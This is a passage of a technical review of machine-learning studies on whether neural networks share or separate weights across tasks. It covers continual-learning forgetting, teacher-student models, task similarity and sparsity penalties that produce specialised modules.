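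Their first test adds a third input to XOR, equal to Δ for one answer and −Δ for the other. The network can now rely on the third input and use two kinds of hidden unit, each serving two examples. Or it can use four kinds, one per example. The learning speeds of these solutions are proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}$$

which are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. In simulations, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units matched the faster solution on either side of this value. Below it, they gave each example its own kind of unit, although sharing units between examples would also have worked.

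Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, reach the same crossover without any race. They calculate the smallest sum of squared weights with which each solution can give the right answers:

$$\frac{4}{\Delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}$$

These weight penalties are also equal at $\sqrt{2/3}$. Each is exactly 2 divided by the corresponding speed above, so the solution that learns faster always has smaller weights. This task therefore can't show whether networks reach a solution because it learns faster or because its weights are smaller. The difference could matter in longer training. If learning speed determines the solution, it is settled once the error is gone, but a penalty on large weights could keep pushing the network towards a shared solution with smaller weights long afterwards.

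Jarvis and colleagues' main task is closer to learning several tasks at once. The network receives an item and one of three contexts and must list the item's properties. Some properties are the same in every context, and the others apply in only one. The ReLU network behaved like four pathways. One was active in all contexts and learned the average response. Each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts, and no hidden unit was specific to a single context.

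This solution is surprising because a pathway that serves two contexts also produces properties that are wrong for one of them, which other pathways have to cancel. But such a pathway also learns from more examples. Jarvis and colleagues argue that, of all the arrangements a ReLU network can have, this one learns fastest. They prove parts of the argument and compare the last two candidates by simulation. The version with one pathway per context learned more slowly and didn't match the ReLU network's error curve.

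Sharing hidden units means sharing weights here, because the items use the same input units in every context. A hidden unit that is active in two contexts therefore applies the same weights to the items in both.

Sharing increased with the number of contexts. With three, four and five contexts, each context pathway was active in all contexts but one. If the same rule held for two contexts, which Jarvis and colleagues didn't test, the network would have one pathway common to both contexts and one specific to each. That would resemble the partial separation of addition and multiplication. It would also mean that experiments with only two tasks are the least likely to show sharing.

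Adding a second hidden layer left most of this unchanged. All units in the first hidden layer were active for every input, so all contexts shared that layer completely. The pathways separated only in the second layer. The masks for addition and multiplication also overlapped more near the input than in the middle. But with the extra layer, training varied from run to run, and the theory could match only the typical course of learning.

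The method also works only if a few pathways can describe the network. Jarvis and colleagues found these pathways with a simple clustering procedure, which they call preliminary in their conference slides. They tested it on the three-context task, which is far smaller than two-digit multiplication in a network with 12 million weights.

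## Tasks learned one after another

When a network trains on several tasks together, all the tasks start from the same random weights. When it trains on one task and then another, the second task starts from weights already trained on the first. Gradient descent can use those weights as they are, change them (which may damage the first task), or leave them alone and train unused ones. Shared and separate pathways no longer start out equal, because the first task's pathway is already trained when the second task begins.

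Two experiments give opposite impressions of how much a network reuses when it learns tasks one after another, which might be expected to produce more sharing than double addition did. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise the same digits in one scrambled form after another, and it used mostly new weights each time. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the more a second task resembled the first, the more the network reused what it had already learned.

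### Eleven shuffles of the same digits

In *permuted MNIST*, a standard test for learning tasks in sequence, each task shuffles the pixels of the MNIST digits in its own fixed way. The shuffled images look like noise to a person but keep the same information and labels. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, with hidden layers of 800, 800 and 64 units, on 11 of these tasks in turn.

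Only the first layer has to change between tasks. Let P be the matrix that shuffles the pixels, so that the image x becomes Px, and let $W_1$ be the first layer that the network learned for the unshuffled images. Then a new first layer

$$W_1' = W_1P^{T} \qquad\text{gives}\qquad W_1'Px = W_1x$$

because $P^T$ undoes the shuffle. The new layer contains the same numbers as the old one in a different order. The hidden activity is then exactly what it was before, so the network can reuse all its later layers, which hold about half of its 1.3 million weights.

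For each shuffle, Csordás and colleagues trained the weights and a mask together for 30,000 steps. They then froze the weights the mask kept, reset the others to new random values, and started a new mask for the next shuffle. The new mask could include frozen weights, but training could not change them. The exception was the first layer, which they reset before every task and never froze, so that no earlier task could use the weights needed to undo the new shuffle. A network that had to retain all its tasks could not reset its first layer this way, so the design gives an upper bound on transfer.

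They then measured what proportion of each task's weights also belonged to an earlier task. This proportion stayed under 20% while the network had enough free weights, whereas full reuse would have made it 100% from the second shuffle onwards. It rose only once a layer filled up, most clearly in the output layer, which has just 640 weights and filled first.

The late rise is poor evidence that the network had begun to reuse a function, because chance overlap grows as earlier tasks take up more of a layer. Once those tasks fill the layer, every weight the mask keeps is shared, even if the tasks are unrelated.

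### Ability and bias

Csordás and colleagues repeated the experiment with masks that initially favoured old weights. Weights used by the previous task started with about a 0.88 chance of being kept, while fresh weights started with a 0.5 or 0.27 chance. Sharing in the later layers increased considerably, and more so when fresh weights started at 0.27.

The architecture, the images and the loss were the same as before. The first layer again started from random values, so it had to learn to turn each new shuffle into something the old weights could process. The old weights that survived the mask penalty probably contributed to the new task. The network can therefore learn a shared solution in this setting, but it usually doesn't, because training has no bias towards that solution when fresh weights are just as easy to use.

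This result narrows the routing explanation for double addition, which says that gradient descent has trouble bringing two sets of inputs into a common code. Here it did so once there were fewer fresh weights available for building a separate code. Timing may explain why. When fresh weights are plentiful, they and the first layer can develop a new code together before the first layer matches the old one. If only about a quarter of the fresh weights are present at any step, most corrections reach the first layer through old weights, which pulls its code towards the old one.

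Csordás and colleagues point out that this isn't a general remedy, because one usually doesn't know which weights a new task should reuse. The experimenters knew this in advance for the shuffled digits.

### A student with two teachers

Lee and colleagues ran a *teacher-student* experiment with a much smaller network and could set how similar its tasks were. In this kind of experiment, the teacher is a fixed network with random weights that supplies the correct answers, and the student is a second network trained on those answers. The teacher's weights are not given to the student, but the experimenters know them and can compare them with the student's at any point.

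In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. The student's output on task t is

$$\hat y^{\,t} = h_1^{t}\,g\!\left(\frac{w_1\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\right) + h_2^{t}\,g\!\left(\frac{w_2\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

where x is a list of D random numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the incoming weights of the two hidden units, and g is an S-shaped function. Both tasks use the same incoming weights, but each has its own output weights $h^t$. The student has exactly enough room for both tasks. Ideally, one unit would learn the first teacher, and the other would then learn the second teacher while the first unit stayed as it was.

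The similarity of the tasks is the overlap between the teachers' incoming weights:

$$V = \frac{1}{D}\,w^{\text{teacher 1}}\cdot w^{\text{teacher 2}}$$

At V = 1 the teachers are identical, and at V = 0 their weights are unrelated. Lee and colleagues tracked three more overlaps of the same form. Q measures the overlaps among the student's units, including each unit's overlap with itself, which gives the size of its weights. R measures the overlaps between the student's units and the first teacher's, and U does the same for the second teacher. When D is very large, these numbers follow a closed set of equations, so all of training can be calculated. The calculated forgetting agreed with simulations.

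By the end of the first task, one student unit matched the first teacher almost exactly and the other was nearly inactive. What happened next depended on V:

| Similarity | Unit already in use | Idle unit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0 | moves slightly, then returns | learns the second teacher | little |
| Intermediate | moves away from the first teacher | becomes partly active | most |
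| V = 1 | moves at first, then returns | stays almost idle | little |

A solution with no forgetting existed for the student at every value of V, but gradient descent came close to it only when the teachers were nearly identical or nearly unrelated.

### Why the middle is worst

Forgetting depends on how far the second task moves the unit already in use, and on how much that movement damages the first task. Just after the switch, this unit moved faster when the tasks were more similar, while the idle unit moved more slowly. But Lee and colleagues also calculated what the error on the first task would be if the student gave its old unit over to the second teacher. That error was highest for unrelated tasks (V = 0), where the student hardly reuses the unit. At V = 1, the student does reuse it, but this doesn't harm the first task. At intermediate values, the student reuses the unit enough to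 do damage.

The update rule helps explain why similarity attracts reuse. For an error $e = \hat y - y$, each step changes a unit's incoming weights by an amount proportional to

$$-\,h_k^{t}\; g'\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\right) e\,x$$

so a unit with a small output weight for the current task receives only small corrections. The output weight itself grows when the unit's activity is correlated with the correct answers. If the teachers are unrelated, the old unit's activity has no correlation with the new answers, its new output weight stays small, and its incoming weights are left largely alone. With similar teachers, the output weight grows quickly and larger corrections follow. With identical teachers, the corrections soon stop because the unit already computes what the task needs.

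Two standard methods against forgetting shift this balance. *Elastic weight consolidation* adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the first task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight i after the first task, $F_i$ estimates how much the first task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising λ led the student to use its idle unit more for the second task. More similar tasks needed a higher λ for this, but at λ = 10,000 the error curves for different values of V nearly coincided, as if the student were learning the second task with the idle unit whatever the value of V.

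*Interleaved replay* instead mixes examples of the first task into the training on the second. It worked much better than the penalty when the teachers were nearly identical or unrelated, but intermediate similarity remained the hardest case no matter how often the first task's examples were replayed. At intermediate similarity, a student that started from random weights and trained on both tasks together did better on both than one that started from the solution to the first task. Weights learned on a related task can therefore be a worse starting point than random ones.

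### From one unit per task to images

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. A network with eight hidden units first learned to tell two classes apart. Its second task used blends of the first images with images from two other classes:

$$x = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2$$

They blended the labels in the same proportion. At α = 1 the second task continues the first, and at α = 0 it uses entirely new images. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate values of α.

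There is no teacher to compare the network with here, so Lee and colleagues measured each unit's *importance* by how much the test error rose when they silenced it. One or two units dominated the first task. For each network, they multiplied every unit's importance for the first task by its importance for the second and summed the products, so the total is high if the same units matter for both. The average total over 200 runs generally increased with α. Individual runs varied widely, but the whole distribution shifted upwards.

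This supports the idea that similar tasks reuse the same units, though less directly than the student's overlaps do. Blending changes the inputs as well as the correct answers, and all clothing images share features such as edges, so even α = 0 doesn't give unrelated tasks. The total would also rise if silencing units did more damage at higher α, without any change in which units mattered.

The explanation depends on the first task leaving an idle unit behind. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, showed that this depends strongly on the starting weights. They analysed a linear network with two hidden units, each of which forms a pathway with incoming weights w and one output weight h. During training, the imbalance

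$$\lambda = h^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$$

stays constant. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) For standardised inputs, a pathway's learning speed is governed by

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}$$

where s measures how strongly the inputs predict the outputs. If one pathway starts with a much larger output weight than the other, relative to its incoming weights, it can finish learning before the other has properly begun. It then does the whole task and leaves the other idle. If the two are more evenly matched, both learn part of the task.

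When Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that prevented specialisation, the hump disappeared and forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more similar. This is because when both units of the two-unit student serve the first task, learning an unrelated second task has to change units already in use. Earlier work had attributed specialisation to the shape of the nonlinearity, but Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU network that specialised and a network with an S-shaped nonlinearity that didn't. Lee and colleagues had found specialisation in every teacher-student variant they tried, so the 2025 result limits their explanation to a particular range of starting weights.

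Some other settings show no hump either. Transformers can learn from examples in their input without changing any weights, so this kind of learning cannot recruit idle units. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) varied the angle between tasks in this setting and found that earlier tasks helped when the angle was small and did increasing harm as it grew. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied agents that learn from rewards, found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own. Its results differed across three levels of task difficulty, and it had few pairs of tasks at the extremes of similarity, so it could easily have missed a hump.

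### New inputs and new answers

The shuffled-digit and teacher-student experiments change different things between tasks. In the teacher-student experiment, both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution and share a first layer, but each has its own output weights. In the shuffled-digit experiment, the labels stay the same, but the pixels are shuffled in a new order for each task and the first layer starts over.

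Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out the consequences of each kind of change. In his model, a few hidden variables s generate both the inputs and the correct answers:

$$x = As \qquad\qquad y = Bs$$

A determines how the variables appear in the input, and B determines what the answers are. Between tasks, the two matrices change separately. The correlation between the old and new A is $\rho_a$, the feature similarity, and the correlation between the old and new B is $\rho_b$, the readout similarity. For a linear network with a single layer of trained weights, the average results are

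$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b-\rho_a) \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = 1-\rho_a^2(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1)$$

Transfer is how well the network does on the second task before training on it, and retention is how well it does on the first task after learning the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an untrained network. The formulas give:

| Change between tasks | $\rho_a$ | $\rho_b$ | Transfer | Retention |
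|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs partly new | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Inputs entirely new | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers partly new | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers entirely new | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Retention suffers far more when the answers to familiar inputs change than when only the inputs change. If only the inputs change, the loss of retention is $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$, which is zero when $\rho_a$ is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. This curve has the same shape as the hump in the teacher-student experiment, but its peak is only 1/16. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) also found a hump in nonlinear students when the two tasks had identical readouts.

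Shuffling the pixels belongs in the third row. Nothing the network has learned helps with the new images at first, and learning them hardly affects performance on the old ones. In Hiratani's simulations with digits, retention stayed high when he shuffled the pixels, but both transfer and retention fell below chance when he changed the correct answers. The low sharing that Csordás and colleagues found fits this pattern, but the formulas can't fully explain it because the linear model has only one layer of weights. It therefore can't show how a network could learn a new first layer and reuse its later ones.

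Lee and colleagues measure how far training moves the units already in use, whereas Csordás and colleagues freeze the weights in use and measure how many of them the next task's mask keeps. The difference between units and weights matters little in the student's first layer because every input reaches every unit in both tasks. A unit that serves both tasks therefore uses the same incoming weights for both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in other networks, the trade-off may occur between groups of units or subnetworks.

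Freezing may matter more, because it allows a new task to use an old weight only at its old value. The strong penalty in the teacher-student experiment comes close to freezing, and it pushed even fairly similar tasks onto the idle unit. Every shuffle of the digits needs the same later layers, so the frozen weights there would be exactly right if the first layer reproduced the old code. Until it does, the frozen weights receive the wrong code and can't adapt to it, while fresh weights can. If Csordás and colleagues had left the old weights free to change, the network might have reused more of them, but it would have forgotten earlier shuffles.

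Tasks can also be "similar" in different senses. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) measures similarity by training a network on one task and testing it on another without further training. Two shuffles of the same digits would probably count as unrelated by this measure, although anyone who knows how the images were made would call the tasks almost identical. The two experiments are compatible if similarity means how useful the network's existing weights are when the new task begins. A task that needs the same computation on differently encoded inputs doesn't count as similar in this sense.

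### People and networks on the same tasks

However, a new set of inputs doesn't always prevent sharing. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues gave people and small linear networks the same sequence of tasks. In task A, the learners learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. The winter position was always the summer position rotated by a fixed angle, such as 120°. Task B had six new plants, and its rotation was either the same as in task A or different by 30° or 180°. The learners then returned to task A.

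Each plant had its own input unit, so the two tasks had separate inputs but shared output units. The networks' hidden activity for the two tasks lay in the same plane when the rotations were the same or differed by 30°, and in perpendicular planes when they differed by 180°. After a 30° change, the networks applied the new rotation to the old plants and had completely forgotten the old rotation, but they forgot nothing after a 180° change.

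The geometry of the correct answers explains much of this. The network gives four outputs for each plant: two coordinates for its summer position s and two for its winter position Rs, where R is the rotation. All the correct answers to one task therefore lie in a plane of points (s, Rs). If the rotation changes by an angle δ, this plane tilts by δ/2. A 30° change tilts it by 15°, so the old output weights produce most of what the new task needs, and training only has to adjust them. A 180° change tilts it by 90°, so the old weights contribute nothing and the network has to build a new pathway.

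These networks reused the old code for new inputs, while the digit network mostly didn't. One difference is that Holton and colleagues kept the trained output weights in place, so corrections to the new plants' input weights passed through them from the start, whereas Csordás and colleagues gave every new shuffle a set of freshly randomised weights in the later layers. Small starting weights also led to more reuse. After a 30° change, the angle between the planes was 0.49° in networks with small starting weights and 75° in those with large ones. The networks with large starting weights forgot much less, but they transferred less to task B and did worse on a plant whose winter position they had never been shown.

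People showed a similar trade-off. Those whose rule changed by 30° transferred more to task B than those whose rule changed by 180°, but were more likely to apply the new rule when they returned to task A. Within the 30° group, 47.5% of those who had learned task B mostly switched to the new rule, and the rest mostly kept the old one. Those who switched had done better on the plant without winter feedback (81% accuracy against 69%), but were worse at remembering individual summer positions (60% against 67%). This resembles the difference between networks with small and large starting weights, although we can't tell from behaviour alone whether people's brains use the same mechanism.

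Similarity can also slow learning when two tasks alternate. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, asked 54 people to predict whether seeds would grow. Growth depended on light and water for one kind of seed, and on position on a map for another. Half the participants had the same underlying rule for both kinds, and the other half had a rule that was flipped between them. During training, people with the same rule were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for those with the flipped rule. The gap shrank with practice and was no longer statistically significant in a later test.

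Menghi and colleagues then trained networks on a simplified version and varied how much the inputs for the two tasks overlapped:

| Inputs of the two tasks | Which pair of tasks the network learned faster |
|---|---|
| Separate | no difference |
| Partly overlapping | flipped rules |
| Identical | same rule |

When the inputs of two tasks partly overlap, activity for one task interferes with the other, and the network has to separate the two. Separating them took longer when the tasks had the same rule. When the inputs are identical and the rule is the same, the network can do both tasks without distinguishing them. The benefit of similar rules therefore depends on the inputs, which supports Csordás and colleagues' emphasis on where data enters the network.

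The result for separate inputs is weaker support than it looks. A flipped rule is the same problem with the signs of some input weights reversed. When no other task uses those inputs, the two versions are equivalent for the network, so it learns them equally fast. Testing whether similarity matters across separate inputs would require rules that can't be turned into each other so easily, such as a sum and a product.

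## Networks with few connections

Most of the networks described so far could use every connection in their architecture. Connections in a brain use energy and take up space, and Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite evidence that brains keep their total length of wiring close to the minimum. Having few connections might make tasks share them, or it might separate tasks by removing the links between them.

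Shi and colleagues cite two earlier studies of simulated evolution in which modular networks emerged without being designed. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, changed the networks' goals over time but built each goal from the same subproblems. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, selected for networks with fewer and shorter connections. Modules here are clusters of densely connected units, which may or may not have functions of their own.

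### Why scarcity could lead to either outcome

Training that penalises every nonzero weight favours reuse wherever two rules need the same intermediate value, because computing it once takes fewer weights. In a network with 14 inputs, for example, one hidden unit shared by both rules has 14 incoming weights, while two separate units have 28.

When a network learns two rules, a penalty on connections removes those that neither rule needs. Suppose two layers have 300 units each, and in each layer half the units work on one rule and half on the other. Of the 90,000 possible connections between the layers, 45,000 link units that work on different rules. If these connections contribute to neither answer, removing them lowers the penalty and leaves two separate subnetworks.

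In principle, a network could both merge the steps that two rules share and separate the rest. But gradient descent changes weights gradually. It can delete a useless connection by shrinking it, whereas merging two copies of a function requires moving one rule over to the other's copy without making that rule's answers worse along the way. One would therefore expect separation to appear more readily than reuse.

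### Two groups that need to exchange one bit

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, the 2021 version of their study, Béna and Goodman built a network from two recurrent groups of 100 units and directly limited the connections between them. Every unit could connect to every other unit in its own group, but only a chosen fraction p of the possible connections ran between the groups in each direction. Each group saw its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

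A group can recognise its own digit without help. To determine which digit the network should return, it needs only one bit from the other group, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. Each group had its own output units, and the group with the highest output value supplied the answer. Training kept the number of cross-connections constant by activating a new one at random whenever an old one fell to zero.

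The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the same connections ran at random. With N units per group, there are 2N² connections inside the groups and 2pN² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1+p). At random it would be one half. Hence

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

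For groups of 100 units, this gives:

| Fraction p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 |

Two equal groups can't score above 0.5, so most of the interesting range of p lies in the last tenth of the Q scale.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For the *bottleneck* measure, they placed a layer of five units between each group and its outputs. After training, they froze everything except the weights leading out of this layer, retrained those weights to identify one of the digits, and recorded the accuracy. The narrow layer is necessary because a full group of 100 units retains so much of the image that retraining the output weights is enough to identify the digit, even if the group's recurrent weights are random.

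The *mask* measure uses trained masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, but always keeps exactly 5% of the weights. Béna and Goodman train a mask to recognise one digit, then count how many of the kept weights lie in each group. They checked that masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones. The third measure, *correlation*, compares a group's activity on two examples that share the group's own digit but differ in the other digit. If the group responds only to its own digit, its activity should be nearly the same for both.

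Each measure gives a group one value for its own digit, $M_{\text{own}}$, and one for the other group's digit, $M_{\text{other}}$. The specialisation score is

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

All three measures of specialisation rose as the number of cross-connections fell, but the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when p fell below about 0.01 (Q above 0.49). The mask measure rose slowly from the start, but not substantially until p fell below about 0.11 (Q above 0.4). Béna and Goodman found that a network could have almost no specialisation at Q = 0.35, which would count as strongly modular for two groups.

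The mask measure may rise earlier because the mask can keep only 5% of the weights. It keeps those that best recognise a digit, which are usually in the group that receives the digit as input. The other two measures also detect a weaker trace of the digit in the other group. A hundred connections over several time steps can easily carry this trace, since telling ten digits apart takes less than four bits.

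High specialisation in this network is also the opposite of reuse. Both groups recognise a digit, and a fully specialised network does this with two separate sets of weights. The double-addition experiment had the same outcome, but here it is partly a result of the network's design. To use a single recogniser for both digits, one group would have to send nearly its whole image to the other, and a few connections can't carry that much information. Low specialisation isn't evidence of reuse, because one group may recognise its digit and send only the result to the other.

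### Group size, outputs and timing

The 2025 version replaces the mask measure with an *ablation* test, which silences a whole group and measures how much worse a common readout then recognises each digit. It also corrects for guessing. If $M(m,k)$ is a measure for group m and digit k, and b is its baseline value, such as 0.1 for guessing one of ten digits, Béna and Goodman compute

$$F_m = \frac{M(m,0)-M(m,1)}{1-b} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{|F_0-F_1|}{2}$$

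A group that identifies its own digit with 95% accuracy and the other with 50% therefore scores about 0.5. The whole network scores 1 only if the groups specialise fully in opposite digits. With groups of just 25 units, all three measures stayed low even at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply near its maximum, as before.

The new experiments vary both the number of units per group and the number of cross-connections. Reducing either can increase specialisation, but which matters more depends on the inputs. When each group receives only its own digit, the number of cross-connections matters more, because information about the other digit can reach the group only through them. When both groups receive both digits, specialisation is much lower and group size matters more. The groups then begin to specialise at about the size where a single group is too small to recognise both digits.

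This seems to contradict the finding by Csordás and colleagues that networks too small for their task share more weights, but the two results involve different limits. A network without enough room for two functions has to use some weights for both. If the network has enough room overall but no single group can hold both functions, each group can take one. Limited capacity can therefore increase or reduce sharing, even in networks with only two tasks.

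The output design also had a large effect on specialisation. With separate outputs, one group often made all the decisions and so had to know both digits, while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, though their measures count it as low specialisation. With a common readout, specialisation was higher throughout and no longer required extremely few connections. Because the 2021 network used separate outputs, its threshold of p = 0.01 partly reflects how the groups competed to answer, and isn't a general limit on how many connections groups can share and still specialise.

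Groups also specialised more when they had to read letters from two different sets than when both read digits from the same set. Specialisation fell when the two digits were often equal, since knowing one then helps predict the other. The result for letters suggests that similarity between tasks matters even when their inputs are separate. The arithmetic experiments did not test this. But Béna and Goodman note that recognising two different sets of letters also takes more capacity, so the groups may have specialised because their capacity was limited.

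Specialisation could change within a single run of the network, even though the weights stayed fixed. When the groups had many cross-connections and the images stayed the same, specialisation dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate and then levelled off. When the experimenters added fresh noise to the images at every step, it kept falling, because each step brought new information to send. They also switched the digits on at random times. While only one digit was visible, both groups came to represent it. When the second appeared, each group first shifted towards representing its own digit, and then specialisation declined again. Measuring activity only at the final step can therefore make a network look less specialised than it was two steps earlier.

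Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) say in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that penalties pushing weights to cluster inside chosen groups don't reliably produce specialised groups either. They left the weights unconstrained and instead kept only the most active group in each layer on for each image. An extra term in the loss makes one group clearly the most active for each image while keeping all groups in use across images. On photographs from 100 classes, related classes went to the same group about three times as often as by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

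### Five rules under a penalty on weights

Shi and colleagues train a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 300 units, without dividing the units into groups. The network receives two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and computes five answers in a single pass: a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b). A separate block of seven output units gives the last seven binary digits of each answer. The network trains on 2,500 of the 16,384 possible pairs.

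The loss combines the average error on the five rules with a penalty on the weights:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} L_r + l\sum_{B}\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}|\theta_q|^{\gamma}$$

Here B runs over the network's four blocks of weights, |B| is the number of weights in a block, and l sets the strength of the penalty. An exponent of γ = 1 gives the *L1* penalty, also known as the lasso, and γ = 2 gives the *L2* penalty.

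Shi and colleagues extract each rule's weights by ablating one weight at a time and keeping the quarter of each block with the largest effects, except for weights with almost no effect. They keep all the biases when they test an extracted part.

They summarise specialisation in a score M. For each selected weight, let $p_r$ be the share of its total importance that belongs to rule r, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs and counting only the rules that selected it. Its concentration on single rules is

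$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

and M is the average of z over a block, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that matters to one rule has z = 1, one that matters equally to two rules has 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five has 0. The median scores after 5,000 rounds of training, estimated from gradients, were:

| Penalty strength (L1) | M in the deepest hidden block |
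|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

Penalty strengths are on the scale of the paper's charts, where 5 corresponds to l = 1 in the loss. The rise in M means that a typical weight in the deepest block went from serving two or three rules about equally to having roughly 95% of its importance for one. M rose less in the middle block and levelled off, and the first block, which connects the inputs to the first hidden layer, stayed only weakly specialised. The separation in the deepest block developed gradually. At strength 5, M was 0.52 there after 1,000 rounds, while without a penalty it hardly rose during training.

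The penalty also made the extracted parts more useful. Without it, the top quarter of the weights did not fully preserve their rule. With a penalty of strength 1, they preserved it much better, and at strength 5, a far smaller part performed almost as well as the full network. Shi and colleagues found similar selectivity with logical rules and pairs of handwritten digits, and in a small transformer.

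### The form of the penalty

At strength 5, the L1 penalty and the *L0.5* penalty (γ = 0.5) both gave small, specialised parts. The L2 penalty gave much larger ones, which preserved their rules less well and had lower scores in the deeper layers. A short calculation shows why the forms might differ. It compares how hard each penalty pushes a small weight towards zero, and what it charges for splitting one unit into two equal copies that together do the same work:

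| Penalty | Push on a weight of 0.01 | Cost of two copies, relative to one unit |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 5 | 1.68 |
| L1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| L2 | 0.02 | 1 |

The L2 penalty pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so useless connections become weak but rarely reach zero. Keeping copies also doesn't increase the L2 penalty. L1 and L0.5 penalties encourage both removing useless connections and merging copies, so we can't predict from this calculation alone whether rules will share weights or use separate ones.

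The comparison uses a strength of 5 for every penalty, but the same strength doesn't penalize weights equally. For weights below 1 in magnitude, the L2 penalty is smaller than the L1 penalty, which is smaller than the L0.5 penalty. Some of the difference may therefore come from the L2 penalty being weaker at this strength. It would be fairer to compare networks with the same accuracy, each trained at a strength suited to its penalty.

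Shi and colleagues support their account with a theorem about linear models, which shows that an L1 penalty can recover exactly the inputs each task needs if those inputs are sufficiently distinguishable from the rest. They suggest that early layers stay shared because their features are too entangled to separate, and that later layers produce more distinct features. But the theorem takes the features as given and applies to each task separately. It doesn't account for the weights that two tasks could save by building a feature together, so it can explain why tasks use separate weights but not why they reuse them.

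### Reuse or separation?

The clearest effect of the penalty is separation in the deeper layers. The early layers remained shared, as one would expect if several rules need the same features of a and b. The penalty doesn't seem to have created this sharing, since the first block was about as unspecialised without it, but it may have helped to preserve it. The penalty averages over each block, and the first block has only 4,200 weights, compared with 90,000 in each of the next two. A weight in the first block therefore adds about 21 times as much to the penalty as an equally large weight in either of the next two, which discourages separate features for every rule especially strongly in the first block.

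The experiment also gives little opportunity for the kind of reuse tested by double addition. Two of the rules, a² and b², are the same function on different inputs, but the network has to compute both in a single pass, so it can't use one squaring circuit for both. The rule a(a+b) is a better candidate because it equals a² + ab, and the network already computes both terms from the same inputs. If the network reuses them, the weights for a(a+b) should overlap more with those for a² and ab than with those for b², which isn't needed to compute a(a+b).

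Changing how much each rule counts in training gives indirect evidence that the rules share computation. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss for ab or a(a+b) by five, average accuracy rose on all five rules. Doing the same for a² or b² helped that rule but harmed the others on average, and doing it for a+b lowered accuracy on every rule, including a+b itself. Shared features could explain the gains, but so could a weaker penalty, because raising one loss without changing the penalty reduces the penalty's relative weight. The extracted parts did become larger in the two conditions where every rule improved.

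### The threshold and the separate outputs

Keeping a fixed quarter of each block could distort the scores. Without a penalty, a weight just above the cutoff for one rule and just below it for the other four counts as belonging to one rule alone, which tends to make the network look more specialised than it is. Under a strong penalty, most weights have no measurable effect, so the selected quarter includes every weight with a noticeable effect. The cutoff therefore probably doesn't create the rise from 0.28 to 0.88, and may hide part of it.

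The shrinking number of weights is harder to dismiss. Suppose each of the five rules selected a random fraction f of a block, and all selected weights mattered equally. The score would then be about

$$M \approx \frac{1-(1-f)^5-f}{4f}$$

which is 0.51 for f = 0.25 and 0.88 for f = 0.05. Without a penalty, the measured 0.28 is well below 0.51, so the rules depend on the same weights more than chance would predict. With a strong penalty, a score near 0.88 could arise just because small sets rarely coincide. In the sparsest network that Shi and colleagues report on, the part extracted for a(a+b) had only about 1.1% of all the weights.

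The high score still describes the network correctly, because M would have been 0 if all five rules had depended equally on the surviving weights, however few there were. It is unclear whether the penalty makes the rules use different weights or only leaves each rule with so few that they rarely overlap. One could test this by randomly reassigning each rule's weights among the surviving ones and comparing the scores.

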